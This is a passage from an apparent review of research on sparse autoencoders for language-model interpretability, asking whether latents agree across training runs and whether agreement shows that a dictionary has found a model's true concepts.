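| Narrower dictionary | often a higher share of stable latents | far fewer stable latents in total | consistent on Gemma, mixed on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M |
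| Longer training | higher, with diminishing returns | compute grows in proportion to tokens | all studies agree; about 8% of latents stayed unstable on GPT-2 |

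## Whether agreement between runs should be a training goal

Nearly every way of making runs agree has a drawback, such as lower explained variance, less breadth or more compute, so it matters what agreement is for. Song and colleagues argue that agreement should be a standard criterion for judging SAEs and a research priority. They mainly ask researchers to report an agreement score with each SAE. Researchers could also choose training settings that raise the score, or build agreement into the loss.

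### The case for prioritizing agreement

The first argument for making agreement a training goal is reproducibility. If a paper describes a circuit made of particular latents and retraining gives a dictionary without them, other researchers can't replicate the circuit. Song and colleagues add that agreement is useful when the training data is private. A hospital might publish a dictionary trained on patient records, with an explanation of each latent. Outsiders couldn't check the explanations against the records, but a latent that recurred in several runs would at least be unlikely to be an accident of one run.

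One objection is that a finding can be reproducible even if the latents behind it are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes a claim of this kind about physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds had a matched cosine similarity of only about 0.35, which the paper describes as "different but equally valid decompositions". Its measure of how localized the causal effects are was stable across physics networks with different seeds, but this doesn't show that the measure would stay stable if the SAE changed. The low similarity isn't evidence that both dictionaries are valid either, because two random dictionaries of 256 atoms in a layer with 64 units would also score about a third. Song and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that circuits consist of latents, so a circuit is hard to validate if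 its parts change from run to run.

They also argue that people who use SAEs already assume the latents are stable. Steering, unlearning and bias removal all target particular latents, and become unreliable if those latents are poorly defined. Yet someone who steers a model with one latent can measure whether the output changes as intended. If it does, the latent works for that purpose whether or not a second run would have learned it. For example, the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on little data often did well on practical tests, even though they shared few latents with the full-data versions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data should depend on the goal, and that claims about individual latents need an explicit reproducibility check.

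Song and colleagues, replying to people who find single runs good enough, accept that latents from one run are useful for exploration. But they want measured stability when someone makes a claim about causes, safety or the model's true units.

Song and colleagues' last premise is that high agreement is attainable, and the main evidence is the matched cosine similarity of about 0.80 between TopK runs on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their own runs, in which SAEs seemed to diverge as scale increased. Choi and colleagues report even higher agreement in some settings with their own method, but say they haven't established whether its gains extend to models with billions of parameters. Song and colleagues concede that not every latent will be universal, but reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, so researchers should measure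 that stability and raise it where they can. They also doubt that the field will achieve this without encouragement, because many papers don't report instability at all.

### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

Agreement between atoms would save little labelling if matched latents had different meanings. The explanations that Song and colleagues compared suggest that most don't. Each rating is an average over 20 pairs:

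| Cosine between matched atoms | Pairs in the dictionary | Similarity of explanations, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The rating doubles between the last two rows of the table, so a high cosine goes with a similar meaning. The table doesn't show exactly how high the cosine has to be, because it gives only one average for the range from 0.58 to 1, and pairs at 0.6 may be less similar in meaning than pairs at 0.95. Although the average cosine is 0.80, about 8% of the pairs have a cosine below 0.34, and their explanations have little in common.

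### One useful dictionary among several

Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to presuppose a single objective decomposition that SAEs can find. They prefer to treat feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided into finer ones. On this view, disagreement between two runs isn't a defect in itself, because the runs may have divided the space differently.

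In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared dictionaries of different widths, mostly on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where they trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

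To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 without a close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest latents in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all the latents whose nearest match had a cosine of at most 0.7 lowered the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. Latents with a higher cosine tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. So the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether and described some of it more coarsely.

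Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of 49,152 atoms with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given only the explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so the Einstein atom may well contain something its listed parts leave out.

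SAEs of the same width agreed by the usual test, with 94% of their latents having a counterpart at a cosine similarity above 0.7. The dictionaries were therefore close to unique at a given width, but Leask and colleagues still found that small ones were incomplete and that many latents in large ones were not atomic. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task or looking for other methods, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Song and colleagues don't dispute that uniqueness is only part of being canonical, but they would secure it before taking on completeness and atomicity.

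### Why agreement doesn't establish truth

The best evidence that agreement between runs indicates a correct dictionary comes from synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, in which agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. For codes, the correlation was 0.99. The tests covered seven methods in 16 settings, with four dictionary sizes and four degrees of imbalance between common and rare atoms. Choi and colleagues recommend agreement as a complementary measure for real activations but say that it doesn't by itself establish recovery.

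Recovery ranged from nearly perfect to almost none across the settings. A correlation over that wide a range can be high even if agreement is a poor guide to which of two fairly good methods is better. Every SAE also had exactly as many latents as there were true atoms, which nobody can arrange for a language model.

Song and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true atoms. The TopK runs in Wang and colleagues' first synthetic test are a counterexample, because they shared errors and so matched each other better than they matched the true atoms.

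An example from Leask and colleagues illustrates how runs might agree on a dictionary that lacks the model's own features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, and every input is a coloured shape. A dictionary of six atoms describes each input with two active latents. A dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length one, the activations for each input add up to 2 with six atoms and to 1.41 with nine. The L1 penalty therefore favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" in every run that has nine latents available. Two such runs could have a matched cosine similarity of 1 even though neither contains an atom for blue. Each combined atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its colour's direction, so even a comparison with the true atoms would count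 it as a match at the usual threshold of 0.7.

Running more seeds wouldn't expose this error, because every run uses the same loss and the same data. Changing the width, sparsity method or training text would be a harder test. Runs that share their starting weights are even less independent, and Brzozowski and Chung argue that agreement is evidence about an atom's validity only if the runs converged from different starting points.

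Agreement becomes even weaker evidence once researchers use it to choose methods. On CLIP, a version of Choi and colleagues' method with thousands of duplicate atoms had higher agreement (0.85) than one with a single duplicate (0.78), so choosing by agreement alone would have meant picking the version with more duplicates.

### Why disagreement doesn't establish error

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs disagree, they can't both have recovered the true concepts, so agreement is a prerequisite for claiming to have found them. For a pair of atoms meant to represent the same concept, this follows from geometry. If each has a cosine of 0.95 with the true atom, their cosine with each other is at least 0.80. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.30 therefore can't both be close to the same true atom.

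Two runs could learn different atoms even if all of those atoms were close to real concepts. Suppose the data contain 1,000 equally common concepts, and each run has room for 400 and learns a random selection of them perfectly. Two runs will then share about 40% of their atoms, although every atom in both is correct. The latent for Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found in one run may be a real example of a correct atom that another run missed. Runs may also learn different axes for the same subspace, and then possibly neither set is the right one.

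In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, SAEs with twice as many latents as true features recovered the features well but agreed less across runs. They suggested that the runs had learned different but individually valid sets of atoms. However, the recovery score pairs each of the 80 features with one latent and ignores the other 80 latents. The disagreement could be mostly among those ignored latents, which needn't be valid.

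It also matters how much the unstable latents contribute. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off latents in GPT-2 SAEs, removing stable latents harmed next-token prediction and explained variance much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Based on how often each kind fires, the unstable group was active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Their figures also imply that, of the 64 latents active on an average token, about 38 are stable, only 3 are unstable, and the remaining 23 or so recur in some runs but not others.

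Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable from its explanation alone. So a typical unstable latent in these SAEs detects a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and removing it has little effect on ordinary text. But Gerasimov and colleagues warn against dismissing unstable latents as noise, because together these latents occupy much the same subspace in every run.

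A control in the same study supports measuring agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable latents collapsed, but many latents still received high-scoring explanations. Someone who judged these SAEs by their explanations alone might have thought the latents represented meaningful concepts.

### Publishing one dictionary for others to use

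If everyone downloads the same dictionary, latent 512 is the same latent for all of them, and another team can reuse its label or replicate a circuit that contains it without retraining anything. The argument about repeated labelling then applies only when someone replaces the dictionary. On Paulo and Belrose's view, a dictionary also doesn't have to agree with other runs to be published, because it is offered as one useful decomposition. Leask and colleagues would advise trying several widths, since no single width suits every task.

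Readers would still benefit from knowing which latents another run would have found. A publisher could train five more SAEs from different random initial weights and list how many of them contain each latent. This would take six times the compute but would not change the published dictionary or its reconstruction. It would also give outsiders the reassurance that Song and colleagues want for private data, although outsiders would have to trust the publisher's count. A penalty for disagreement or a smaller $k$ would be harder to justify for this purpose if it made the dictionary worse.

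### Claiming to have found a model's own concepts

Agreement between runs matters most when people use SAEs to identify the model's own concepts. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement because people use SAEs for steering and oversight, and Song and colleagues take a similar position. If a latent disappears when the seed changes, anyone who claims it is one of the model's own concepts needs other evidence.

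The average match for the whole dictionary gives little support to a claim about one latent, since the average can be 0.80 even if that latent's match is only 0.10. The claim depends on how often the latent recurs in runs with different starting weights, and on whether its codes recur too, because two runs with the same dictionary can still activate different latents. Even if both recur, the "blue square" problem remains. The claim would be stronger if the latent also appeared when the dictionary's width and training data were changed, and if changing its activation altered the model's behaviour as its explanation predicts.

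Agreement between runs can't support a claim that a dictionary lists every concept in the model, because runs that learn the same dictionary also omit the same concepts. A safety check that relies on a complete list fails if even one relevant concept is missing. Paulo and Belrose would abandon the idea that SAEs can produce an exhaustive list. Leask and colleagues think that finding canonical units, if they exist, will require a different method.

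### Searching for unknown concepts

Disagreement between runs can help in a wide search, because each run may find latents the others missed. If training always produced the same dictionary, a latent missing from the first run would be missing from every other run, and only a change in the width, the data or the method could reveal it. Consensus selection would discard a latent that only one run had found.

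Most of what the extra runs add may be of little interest if the word fragments that dominate the unstable latents in GPT-2 are typical. But a latent with a small average effect on ordinary text can still matter when the aim is to find rare behaviour. For example, a latent that fired only when a model was deceiving someone would hardly change the explained variance. Song and colleagues list better consistency for rare but potentially critical features as an open problem.

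They would presumably allow searches of single runs and ask for verification afterwards. Recurrence across runs is one way to verify a latent found this way, but a rare latent might fail that test and still be real. Researchers can also test whether the latent's explanation predicts its activity on new text, and whether switching the latent off has the expected effect. The random GPT-2 is a reason not to rely on the explanation alone.

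A method can make runs agree without finding fewer concepts. Choi and colleagues' method fits the code to each input by optimization instead of predicting it with an encoder. On CLIP, it learned about 9,000 atoms that recurred across seeds, while a ReLU SAE of the same size learned about 4,000. The ReLU SAE had one atom for beer bottles, while theirs had several, for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. These counts include only atoms that recur, so they don't show which method would find more of the rare concepts that a single run usually misses.
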